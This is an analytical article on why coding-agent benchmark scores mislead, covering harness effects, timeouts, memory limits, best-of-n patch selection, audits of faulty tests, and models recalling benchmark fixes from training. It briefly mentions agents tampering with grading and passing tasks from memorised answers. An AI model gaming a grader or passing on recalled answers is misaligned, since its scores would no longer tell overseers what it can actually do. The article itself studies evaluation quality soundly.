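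Then they extended the time limit to as much as 32 times the original. The 20-point gap on GPT-5.4 closed, and the 30-point gap on GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points. With GPT-5.4, Terminus 2 could solve about as many tasks as Codex but needed more time. Both harnesses ran these models at a very high reasoning setting, which makes them slower, so the standard limit probably lowered scores more than it would have at a lower setting.

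On Terminal-Bench 2.1 at the standard limits, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed attempts ended in a timeout. The share was 68% for Claude Code and 18% for Gemini CLI, though the two harnesses ran different models. The grader still tests whatever the agent has left behind after a timeout, and about 12% of the timed-out attempts passed.

Customers find speed useful, so a lead that comes from speed is a real advantage. But someone who leaves an agent running overnight would see a much smaller lead than the one on the leaderboard. Factory published no runs with longer limits, so the share of Droid's 2025 lead that came from speed is unknown. It could be large, because Factory put a lot of work into beating the timeouts.

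The official 2.1 leaderboard allows a cleaner comparison than Factory's, because one team ran every entry. These are the scores on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard in July 2026 for models that appear in both their maker's own agent and Terminus 2:

| Model | Maker's own agent | Terminus 2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex CLI) | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% | +2.7 |
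| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% (Claude Code) | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% (Gemini CLI) | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% (Claude Code) | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% (Gemini CLI) | 74.4% | −8.1 |

Each score has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so the smaller differences may be noise. The model maker's own agent usually scores a little higher, but Google's scored clearly lower with Gemini 3 Pro. The order of Google's two models also changes with the harness, with Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead in Gemini CLI and Gemini 3 Pro ahead in Terminus 2.

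### Smaller gaps in later experiments

Recent experiments on repairing code have mostly found smaller harness effects than Factory did. Liu and Han ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a very small harness whose only tool is a command line. They repeated many of the runs to see how much scores vary between identical runs. No harness led consistently. On the larger of their two sets of tasks, they made twelve comparisons between two harnesses running the same model, and in eight of them the scores were within 5 points of each other. The average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models differed by 0.2 points. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

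There were exceptions in both directions. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one of Alibaba's Qwen models, apparently because the model's replies sometimes hit a length limit and OpenCode did not let it continue. But OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A vendor's demonstration that its harness wins with one model is therefore weak evidence that it would win with others.

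Limits also matter in *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), which gave a model eight minutes per attempt and a context window of 20,480 tokens, far less than current models normally have. One version of the harness kept the whole conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled. This second version raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

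A harness may matter most when the agent is about to run out of something, such as time, context or reply length. That would explain why Droid could gain so much on a benchmark with tight timeouts while Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent nearly tie on SWE-bench. It doesn't obviously explain Liu and Han's 14-point difference, though. None of these experiments included Devin, Droid or Kiro.

Harnesses differ more in cost than in success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but one harness, OpenCode, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, Goose. Liu and Han calculated the cost of runs for five of their seven models from the vendors' list prices and found smaller ratios. The most expensive harness cost under 10%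 more than the cheapest with some models and three to four times as much with another. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, yet Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in a harness called Pi. So a vendor whose agent is no more accurate than its competitors' may still have a price advantage, which a resolve rate doesn't measure.

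### Memory, processors and the eight-hour limit

The computer running the test also affects the score. Engineers at Anthropic noticed that their Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in their computing cluster. Gian Segato explains the cause in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's cluster used that amount as both the guaranteed minimum and the maximum, so it stopped any task that exceeded its memory limit even for a moment. The company hosting the leaderboard's runs allowed short overruns.

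The engineers then ran one Claude model in one harness under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. Up to the threefold setting, the success rate did not change significantly, because most of the attempts that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Between that setting and no limit, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6, because the agent could solve tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out. In total, the success rate rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to the loosest.

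One task, which involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, shows how this happens. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of Python data-science packages. This works if the machine has plenty of memory, but if memory is tight, the machine stops the attempt during installation, before the agent has written any code for the solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. A strict memory limit favours the second approach, so two laboratories with different machines could rank the same two models differently.

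The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less computing power. Five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points in a test of 227 tasks with ten attempts at each. Segato recommends being sceptical of any lead under 3 points until the two set-ups are documented and matched. Anthropic also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, but it did not measure this.

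Small faults in the task environment can have large effects on scores. Buchanan and colleagues describe how the Chinese AI company Z.ai had earlier repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0's environments so that Claude Code would run properly in them. One fix installed a system utility whose absence had been crashing the agent. According to Z.ai, the environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. In their own analysis of failures, Buchanan and colleagues had to exclude roughly 27% of attempts because of infrastructure errors, such as crashed sandboxes and interrupted connections to the model.

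Terminal-Bench 4.0 deals with much of this by making the limits generous. Its team followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with a large surplus of resources and then choosing settings that would not affect the results. Every task now has the same eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still reached it sometimes, partly because its output is so long. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, against 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

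With eight hours available, a slow harness should lose few points for being slow. Gaps like the one between Codex and Terminus 2 ought to shrink, which makes the score a better measure of what an agent can eventually do. The disadvantage is that the score now contains almost no information about speed, so a buyer who cares about waiting time needs a separate figure. (A later section covers submitters who changed the time limits themselves.)

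Readers can also use the new version numbers to see which scores they can compare. When the first number changes, as from 3.0 to 4.0, the agent's task or resources have changed and everyone must run the test again. A change in the second number means the grading has changed, so the team can regrade old attempts without rerunning them. If only the third number changes, old scores remain valid.

### Writing several solutions and choosing one

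An agent can also raise its score by solving the same task several times and submitting the best attempt. Amazon's April 2025 agent, which scored 66% on SWE-bench Verified, could do this. Two scientists from the Q Developer team, Giovanni Zappella and Laurent Callot, later explained the technique in a talk. An automatic transcript of it was published by Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The agent they described works in three steps:

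1. It attempts the task three times in a sealed-off environment, which produces three patches.
2. It runs the project's existing tests on each patch and can discard patches that break something. It never sees the hidden tests.
3. A selection step that relies on a language model picks one of the remaining patches to submit.

With a single patch, the agent solved 51% of SWE-bench Verified. Choosing among three patches added about 4 points. Zappella said the method could be extended to 10 or 25 patches for better results, and that giving the agent special tools for planning and reasoning added another 4 or 5 points. The design matches AWS's description of the April 2025 agent, but the scientists did not connect these figures to its 66% score. Together, the gains would bring the score to only about 60%, so the released agent presumably had a newer model, more candidate patches or some other improvement.

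The extra points are expensive. Suppose each patch costs c dollars. On 100 tasks, generating one patch per task costs 100c and solves 51 tasks, or about 2c per solved task. Generating three patches per task costs 300c and solves 55, so the four additional solutions cost 50c each, about 25 times as much, before counting the cost of running the tests and choosing a patch. That might be worth paying for a bug that would otherwise take an engineer all day, but probably not for routine work. A customer who sees only the 55% score can't work out the cost of the extra solutions.

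Some vendors say whether their agent generated several solutions and selected one. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* gives its coding agent's first-attempt score as 76.1% and states that the company did not use selection. Warp, which sells a terminal program with a built-in agent, said it had tried selection but did not use it in the submission that scored 71%. When an announcement doesn't address selection, the agent may have written more than one solution.

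### The tested agent and the product

A vendor may test an agent that differs from the one it sells. For its 71% submission, Warp switched off web search and MCP, a standard way of connecting an agent to outside tools, although customers can use both. This was sensible because an agent with web search might look up the answer. For its later 75.8% submission with GPT-5, Warp said it used the same agent and tools that it ships.

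Factory tested Droid with no person involved and all permission checks switched off, which was safe because each task ran in a sandbox. Droid will be slower, and perhaps less successful, at a company that makes it ask before running certain commands. Amazon's customers could start the April 2025 agent by typing `/dev` in their code editor, but AWS did not say whether the agent would write as many candidate solutions for them as it had for the benchmark. If a product chooses a model automatically, a customer's task may go to a cheaper model than the one that produced the advertised score.

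Products also change after the test. Liu and Han cite research by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who found that popular harnesses released more than two versions a day. Over 35 consecutive releases of one harness, with the model fixed, token use nearly doubled but the score did not improve significantly. An old estimate of that harness's running cost would therefore have been badly wrong, even though its old score would still have been about right.

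Much of what a vendor builds may not affect its benchmark score. Verdent removed its agent's advanced tools, leaving only a command line and basic tools for reading, writing and editing files, and its score on SWE-bench Verified changed very little. Verdent maintains that the advanced tools clearly help with real engineering work. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but it could be right. Callot said that customers' requests often require changes to three, five or ten files, while the benchmark's tasks usually involve one, and that customers often write fewer than 100 characters, while the benchmark's descriptions typically run to more than 1,000. SWE-bench therefore offers little opportunity to measure the benefit of tools that help an agent explore a large project or work out a vague request.

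### Testing every model in the same harness

One response to this variation is to run every model in the same harness. The SWE-bench team does this on its "bash only" leaderboard, where every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, because entries on its full leaderboard range from simple loops to systems that write several solutions and review them. With a shared harness, the harness doesn't directly explain why two models get different scores. The team says it doesn't adjust the set-up to get higher scores. It also warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, because the way a model issues commands has changed.

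Epoch AI's harness includes a text editor in Anthropic's style and a patch tool in OpenAI's style, so that neither company's models have to use an unfamiliar format. Each task has a limit of 2 million new tokens, plus 20 million read from a cache. Epoch AI says models reach these limits only when something has gone wrong, such as getting stuck in a loop. In February 2026 it upgraded the harness, environments and token limits together, and the same models scored significantly higher, so the earlier scores had understated their abilities. Epoch AI now shows only the newer results by default.

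A shared harness can't be perfectly neutral. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching harnesses changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, so a harness that suits one model may hold another back. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on records from one harness scored as much as 29 points lower when moved to another. Evaluators can adapt the harness to each model, but they may end up tuning it to the benchmark, and the scores no longer come from the same test.

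A more basic objection for buyers is that mini-SWE-agent is not sold as a supported product. Testing with a common harness measures the model and leaves out everything that Cognition, Factory or Amazon has added to it. Epoch AI accepts this. It recommends a standard harness for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best current systems can do, so it runs some models in Claude Code and Codex.

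Liu and Han's results weaken the objection for some products. In their larger test, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent scored within a couple of points of each other on SWE-bench Verified with each of the four models, so the common-harness score was a good estimate of Claude Code's score. There is no comparable evidence for Devin, Droid or Kiro. A buyer can use common-harness results to judge the models these products offer, but any further improvement a vendor claims needs its own test, comparing the product with the common harness on the same model, limits and machine.

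## Checking whether the tests judge correctly

Devin solved Django task 16983 only after seeing the hidden tests, which require an error message that an agent could not guess. The message begins "The value of 'filter_horizontal[0]' cannot include", and an agent that added the right check but worded the message differently would fail. In March 2024 Cognition concluded that no agent could get a perfect score on SWE-bench without seeing the tests.

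The developer who wrote that test did nothing wrong. The message already existed, and the test was meant to confirm that this particular change worked and would keep working. SWE-bench instead uses the test to judge code written by someone who has read only the bug report. This leads to two kinds of error. A false fail is a correct solution that the grader rejects, usually because the test depends on some detail of the human fix. A false pass is a wrong or incomplete solution that the grader accepts because the test's author didn't check things that the human fix already got right.

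### Where false fails come from

Developers often settle the details of a fix in discussions that the agent never sees. In scikit-learn task 14520, a user reported that a text-processing tool ignored its `copy` option. The maintainers decided to phase the option out, and the hidden test requires a warning with the exact text they agreed on while reviewing the change. An agent might reasonably make the option work instead. OpenAI considered the task nearly impossible for an agent that had only the user's report.

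*Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, distinguishes hidden test cases, which can be fair, from hidden requirements, which are unfair. If the task is to read any valid JSON file, a test can fairly use a JSON file that the agent has never seen. If the task asks for JSON and CSV support, a test that also requires YAML is unfair. It is also unfair for a test to accept only one unpublished wording of a log entry when the task just asked for an error log.

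A correct patch can also fail because the test cannot run properly, however the task is worded. Epoch AI found that some of the 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks it leaves out have tests that need network access, or a version of the project that is incompatible with the software the task installs.

### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI set out to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. It drew 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks at random and had three developers review each one separately. They rated the severity of two main problems from 0 to 3: descriptions that were too vague, and tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if even one reviewer rated either problem 2 or higher.

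The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. With other problems included, OpenAI dropped 68.3%, which left about 540 tasks. It kept 500 of these, including as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour. The rule threw out some good tasks, which OpenAI accepted in order to have more confidence in the rest. GPT-4o's success rate rose even among tasks of similar difficulty, so an easier mix of tasks does not fully explain its higher score on Verified.

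Neither of the main questions was about wrong solutions that pass the tests. Reviewers could mention in a comment box that a test was easy to fool, but nobody asked them to look for such solutions. "Verified" therefore means that people had checked the tasks for unfair failures, and it is much weaker evidence that the tests reject wrong solutions.

### The February 2026 audit

The screening also missed many tasks that unfairly fail solutions. In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked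 every problem they reported.

They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The task counts below follow from OpenAI's percentages.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow: the tests require a detail of the human fix that the task doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Too wide: the tests check behaviour that the task didn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
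| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

Task 4551 from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. Pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The user wanted a parameter marked as a string to appear that way in the diagram. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, but the hidden test file imports the function by name in its opening lines. If an agent names its helper something else or doesn't write one, Python stops at the import and runs none of the tests in the file, so the agent fails without having its diagrams checked.

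The hidden tests for SymPy task 18199 are too wide because they cover three issues, while the task description covers only one. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The described bug is that the function leaves out the solution 0 when p divides a exactly, as with a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. An agent can fix this with a small addition, but the human pull request also closed two other issues, and one of its changes made the function work when p is not a prime number. OpenAI's models often fixed the described bug but failed on the other two issues.

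The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 kept failing them. Unfair tests are one cause of such failures, so the rate shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark. o3 consistently solved the other 362 tasks, so their tests accept at least some agent-written solutions. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. The true share could be higher, because tasks with weak tests are easy to pass and would seldom have been among the 138.

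An agent that failed all 82 of those tasks could score at most 83.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 later scored 87.6%, or about 438 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 20 or so of the flawed ones. OpenAI had called them "extremely difficult or impossible", but an agent can sometimes guess a name like `get_annotation`, and it may also remember the human fix from its training. OpenAI found evidence of such remembering, which the next section covers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

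### The July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI collected the tests for SWE-Bench Pro in much the same way as those for SWE-bench, but took them from pairs of consecutive commits (saved versions of a project). Deng and colleagues criticised other benchmarks for discarding ambiguous issues. They supplied requirements and function names with each task, which should have prevented failures like the one on pylint-4551.

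They didn't prevent enough of them. In July 2026, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter looked at the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways:

- AI agents based on Codex examined each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a real gap in the instructions from one that an agent could fill by following the project's habits. A researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731.
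- Five software engineers reviewed each task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The two reviews agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases. Two of the four main types were the narrow and wide tests from February, renamed "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". The other two were misleading instructions and tests that covered too little of the requested feature. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the 30% excludes any faults in them.

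OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro less than five months after making it. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) reported accusations that OpenAI had turned against the benchmark because xAI's Grok 4.5 had just overtaken it. The timing doesn't show whether the tasks are broken, and Datacurve, a different company, had published similar complaints in May. But outsiders can't check whether the tasks are broken from what OpenAI released. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) objects that OpenAI didn't say which tasks it had judged broken. With that list, anyone could recalculate a vendor's score on the sound tasks alone.

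### Why broken tasks can add to a score

The best score on the public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, and an agent that solved every sound task would get 70 points from them. At least 10 of the 80.3 points must then come from broken tasks:

points from broken tasks ≥ score − share of sound tasks = 80.3 − 70 = 10.3

The leading model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks. The agents counted 531 sound tasks, so at least 56 of those passes (7.7 percentage points) were on broken tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, which raises the minimum to 105 (14.4 points). These are minimums because they assume the model passed every sound task. If 30% of the benchmark is broken and the model passed only 90% of the sound tasks, about 17 points of its score came from broken tasks.

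An agent can still pass a broken task. A task with low coverage is broken because it is too easy to pass. On a task with overly strict tests, an agent may happen to choose the required name, follow a project convention that leads to it, or already know the human fix. The auditors may also have been wrong about some tasks.

Low coverage can't be the whole explanation. The engineers named it as the main fault in about 69 tasks. Even if the leading model passed all of them, it must have passed at least 36 other tasks that the engineers considered broken. The same calculation with the agents' counts gives at least 26.

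The calculation gives a minimum for how many points came from tasks with unreliable grading, but it doesn't show how many of those points were undeserved. Subtracting 10 points from the score therefore wouldn't correct it. A correct solution can happen to match an overly strict test, and it deserves its pass. The agent may also have lost points it deserved on other broken tasks.

### Wrong solutions that pass

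To find false passes, researchers have to write better tests and run old solutions against them. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to generate extra tests for SWE-bench, because the tests in pull requests often missed patches that left the bug in place. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied the same problem in SWE-bench and its Verified subset.

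*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests in two stages. It first aimed them at parts of the code that the original tests had never run. A test can run a line of code without checking that the line does the right thing, and the second stage addressed this with mutation, which plants deliberate faults to see whether the tests catch them. The second stage raised the number of tasks with improved tests from 198 to 251, whereas the first had added only 8.

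*SWE-ABS* reports that the stricter tests showed one in five of the AI-written solutions that had passed to be wrong. At that rate, a model with a score of 80% would have about 64% of its solutions right. In a sample of 100 rejected solutions, 46 had faulty logic that happened to work on the tested examples, and another 29 fixed the main case but missed related ones. The rest mixed up types of data, such as text and numbers, or went wrong at the edges of the permitted range. Many of these mistakes would be hard to spot in a quick demonstration.

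But stricter tests can bring back false fails by rejecting patches that lack behaviour the human fix includes but the task never mentioned. *TestJack* (2026), another method for auditing benchmarks, therefore checks whether the instructions state a requirement. A patch that ignores a stated requirement is wrong, but an agent that misses an unstated one may have done everything it was asked to do. *TestJack* adds that agents may notice an unstated requirement and skip it anyway, because harnesses often tell them to make minimal changes and training on tests doesn't reward untested behaviour.

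### What Datacurve's percentages are shares of

Datacurve measured both kinds of error in one audit, which it published in May 2026 along with a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each task, which makes 900 runs per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the results:

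| Benchmark | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24.0% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

One false fail closely resembled pylint-4551. The human developer had reorganised a private helper function, but the agent had put the same logic directly where it was needed, so the test failed when it tried to import the helper. The false passes included features for which the agent had written only placeholder code.

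VentureBeat wrote that the graders "accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time", which sounds like a share of the wrong solutions. The figures could also be shares of the passes and fails, or of all runs. Suppose an agent officially passes half its runs. The corrected score depends heavily on which reading is right:

| If the percentages are shares of… | Calculation | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
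| all runs | 50 − 8.5 + 24 | 65.5% |
| wrong solutions and correct solutions | (50 − 8.5) ÷ (1 − 0.085 − 0.24) | 61.5% |
| official passes and official fails | 50 − (8.5% of 50) + (24% of 50) | 57.8% |

The 8.5% and 24% must be shares of all runs, because they add up to about Datacurve's overall error rate, which VentureBeat gives as 32% of the reviewed runs. Under either of the last two readings, the overall rate would be a weighted average of the two figures, so it could not exceed 24%. Datacurve's own summary gives 8% and 25%, which also add up to about a third.

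In Datacurve's sample, the grader wrongly failed nearly three times as many results as it wrongly passed, and the average official score was 15.5 points too low. A vendor can't correct its own score by adding 15.5 points, because the error rates vary between agents. The model that scored 80.3% failed only 19.7% of tasks, so the 24% rate of false fails can't apply to it. The rates are averages over ten configurations, some of them much weaker, and a stronger agent will have a different mix of errors.

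Datacurve's 32% and OpenAI's 30% also measure different things, because Datacurve counted runs and OpenAI counted tasks. A broken task can still produce correct verdicts, for instance by failing an agent whose patch really is wrong. The near match in the numbers is a coincidence, but the two audits broadly support each other, since both found serious faults in SWE-Bench Pro by different methods.

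Datacurve's estimate is also rougher than 900 runs would suggest, because there were only 30 tasks and all the runs on a task share the same tests. One task whose tests rejected every correct solution could raise the false-fail rate by as much as 3.3 points, so about seven such tasks could produce the whole 24%. A different sample of 30 tasks might have given a noticeably different figure. The judge was a language model, which also makes mistakes. According to the write-up of a conference talk by a Datacurve engineer (Shi, 2026, in *DeepSWE*), the company's later technical report describes the result as disagreement between the grader and the judge, which is more accurate than "error rate".

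Faulty tests may affect agents' ranking less than their scores. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, found that 25 of the 98 graded milestones in the SWE-Milestone benchmark had a test that relied on an unstated name or file path that an agent could not infer. Parts of the code with this problem failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without it. Yet the ranking held up when Ding removed the affected tests. In four other benchmarks Ding examined, a third or more of the tasks had the problem where the instructions came from release notes or a language model's summary, and almost none did where people had screened the tasks or written them to go with the tests.

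### DeepSWE

DeepSWE takes the approach that did best in Ding's comparison. Its 113 tasks come from 91 open-source projects in five languages, and engineers wrote each task and its tests from scratch. Many of them maintain or regularly contribute to the project their task is based on. Nobody has submitted the solutions to the projects, so there is no public fix to copy. Compared with SWE-Bench Pro, the instructions are about half as long, but the reference solutions are more than five times as long, averaging 668 lines.

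The tests check what the program does. In Shi's example, a function must support two ways of calling a hook, one that returns immediately and one that the program has to wait for. The tests call the function both ways and check the outcome. They don't import private helpers, so the agent can organise its code in any way. Testing both ways also guards against false passes, because Claude models often built only the immediate version, which would have passed a test of that version alone.

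Datacurve's *DeepSWE* reports that, since version 1.1, the grader has extracted the agent's changes as a patch and tested them in a separate, clean container, so the agent can't tamper with the grading. Epoch AI reports that each configuration attempts every task four times in mini-SWE-agent, without internet access. Running out of time or context counts as a failure, but an infrastructure fault doesn't.

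In May 2026 GPT-5.5 led with 70%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero, although it had scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro. By 1 July Claude Fable 5 led. Datacurve presents the wide spread as a sign of a better benchmark, and VentureBeat suggested that weaker models had been overperforming on easier and possibly contaminated tests. But larger tasks could produce much of this spread even if the grading were no better, so the spread is weak evidence that the tests judge correctly. The case for that depends on the audit.

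The audit would be more convincing if someone else repeated it. Datacurve wrote DeepSWE, designed the comparison in which DeepSWE did much better than SWE-Bench Pro, and used a model as the judge. Its business is building training data for coding models, which a respected benchmark could help promote. But it published the tasks, the agents' logs and the harness, so others can check its work.

Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, did so within days, running each reference solution through its own tests for less than a dollar in total. All 113 failed at first because Kim's machine lacked a component. After Kim fixed that, four still failed, and they failed again when run alone. Kim could not tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests were unreliable or some software had changed since the release. A task that rejects its own reference solution may well reject correct solutions from agents.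 Four tasks in 113 is a far smaller problem than OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro, but Kim's check was also far less demanding, since it can't detect tests that are too narrow or too weak. Writing tasks by hand doesn't prevent defects, which were found in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks.

Kim also criticised Datacurve's statement that mini-SWE-agent matches or beats the model makers' own harnesses. That statement rests on ten tasks with one run each, too few to support a conclusion either way. DeepSWE also covers only part of a programmer's work, with few tasks about locating bugs or reorganising existing code, and none in Java or C++.

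Scale AI also has a stake in the dispute, since it sells evaluation services to the laboratories whose models it ranks. It has apparently not answered either audit in public. It could fairly object that both audits covered only the public tasks and don't show how well the tests work on its two private sets.

### Graders that go beyond fixed tests

Fixed tests force a compromise over how detailed the instructions should be. Short instructions may leave out something the tests depend on, while instructions that list every name and requirement leave the agent less to work out for itself. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) illustrates the second problem with a SWE-Bench Pro task about adding Google Books as a source for a library catalogue. The task's instructions are 6,008 characters long and mention about 39 names from the code.

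Snorkel AI, which makes a competing benchmark, gives agents shorter requests that read like messages from a colleague. A second agent then reads the submitted solution and writes tests to fit it, following a recipe from a human expert. A solution with an unexpected function name can pass because the tests use that name. This approach should reduce false fails, but it makes the grader harder to audit. Anyone can read a fixed test file and find the import of `get_annotation`, but when an agent writes the tests, someone has to check that they are equally demanding for every solution. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) instead grades against criteria written by maintainers, which a later section examines.

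## Checking whether the agent already had the answer

An agent can pass even perfect tests by copying an existing fix instead of working one out. Developers fixed SWE-bench's bugs in public, often years ago, so their solutions are in the projects' histories, on GitHub, and in much of the text that companies use to train models.

| How the answer reaches the agent | Evidence that reveals it |
|---|---|
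| The model saw the task or its fix in training (contamination) | What the model can recite without seeing the code; lower scores on tasks it has not seen |
| The agent finds the fix during the test (a solution leak) | The log of the run; a lower score once the evaluator closes off the sources |
| The people submitting the result supply it | The submitted agent's files and settings; a rerun by somebody else |

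### What models remember of SWE-bench Verified

Cognition acknowledged in March 2024 that the training data of the models inside Devin would include the benchmark's projects, but pointed out that the models it compared Devin with had the same problem. That is a fair defence of the comparison if all the models saw about the same amount of those projects, but it doesn't show how well Devin does on projects it has never seen, which a customer with private code needs to know.

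OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own models. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In Django task 14725, the hidden tests use a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django's developers did add it in version 4.1. The model had apparently learned this from the release notes. The task starts from the code as it stood before that release, so this knowledge, though useful in ordinary work, gave the model a hint about what the hidden tests would check.

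To find out how common this was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task in the benchmark.

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, its description, the human fix and the hidden tests.
2. It questioned the target model over up to 15 turns. It could rewrite the model's instructions, rephrase the question or supply the opening words of the reply, and it could change tactics in response to earlier answers.
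3. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new detail about the task the reply contained and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong".
4. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its questions. OpenAI also reviewed by hand the strong examples that it published.

All three models recalled specific tasks, and OpenAI published one example from each. GPT-5.2 was given part of a sentence from Django task 11451 and wrote the two lines that the developers had added to avoid a needless database query. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the lines before the code that looks for the username under another name, which could block valid logins on a site that identifies users by email address.

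Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method involved in an Astropy task and quoted the relevant code and its comment word for word. The human fix deleted that code, so any agent attempting the task could have read it in the project. The memory was useful only for identifying which lines to delete. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task ID, recited details of the description and fix for Django task 11099, including line numbers. That fix changes the end of two text patterns, and the issue description Gemini recited includes the change.

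These examples are good evidence that the models had seen the tasks or the original fixes, but much weaker evidence that any model needed that memory to pass. The same probe found rarer and milder contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model produced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro partly for this reason, but later withdrew the recommendation because of faulty tasks.

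### How many points memory adds

OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks on which each model showed strong contamination, and that number couldn't be converted into points anyway. GPT-5 could see the answer and had many turns to draw it out of the model being tested, whereas an agent taking the benchmark gets no such prompting and might have solved the task without having memorized the answer. But a model that can't reproduce a fix may still have memorized which file needed changing. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, but some of the passes on them may have been lucky guesses, and memorization may have helped on ordinary tasks too.

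Comparing an agent's patch with the human fix doesn't establish whether the agent already had the answer either. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that a model can arrive at the same patch by following the issue, or remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes tasks on reorganising code, agents' passing patches did not look like word-for-word copies of the originals, which makes recitation unlikely but doesn't rule out partial memory.

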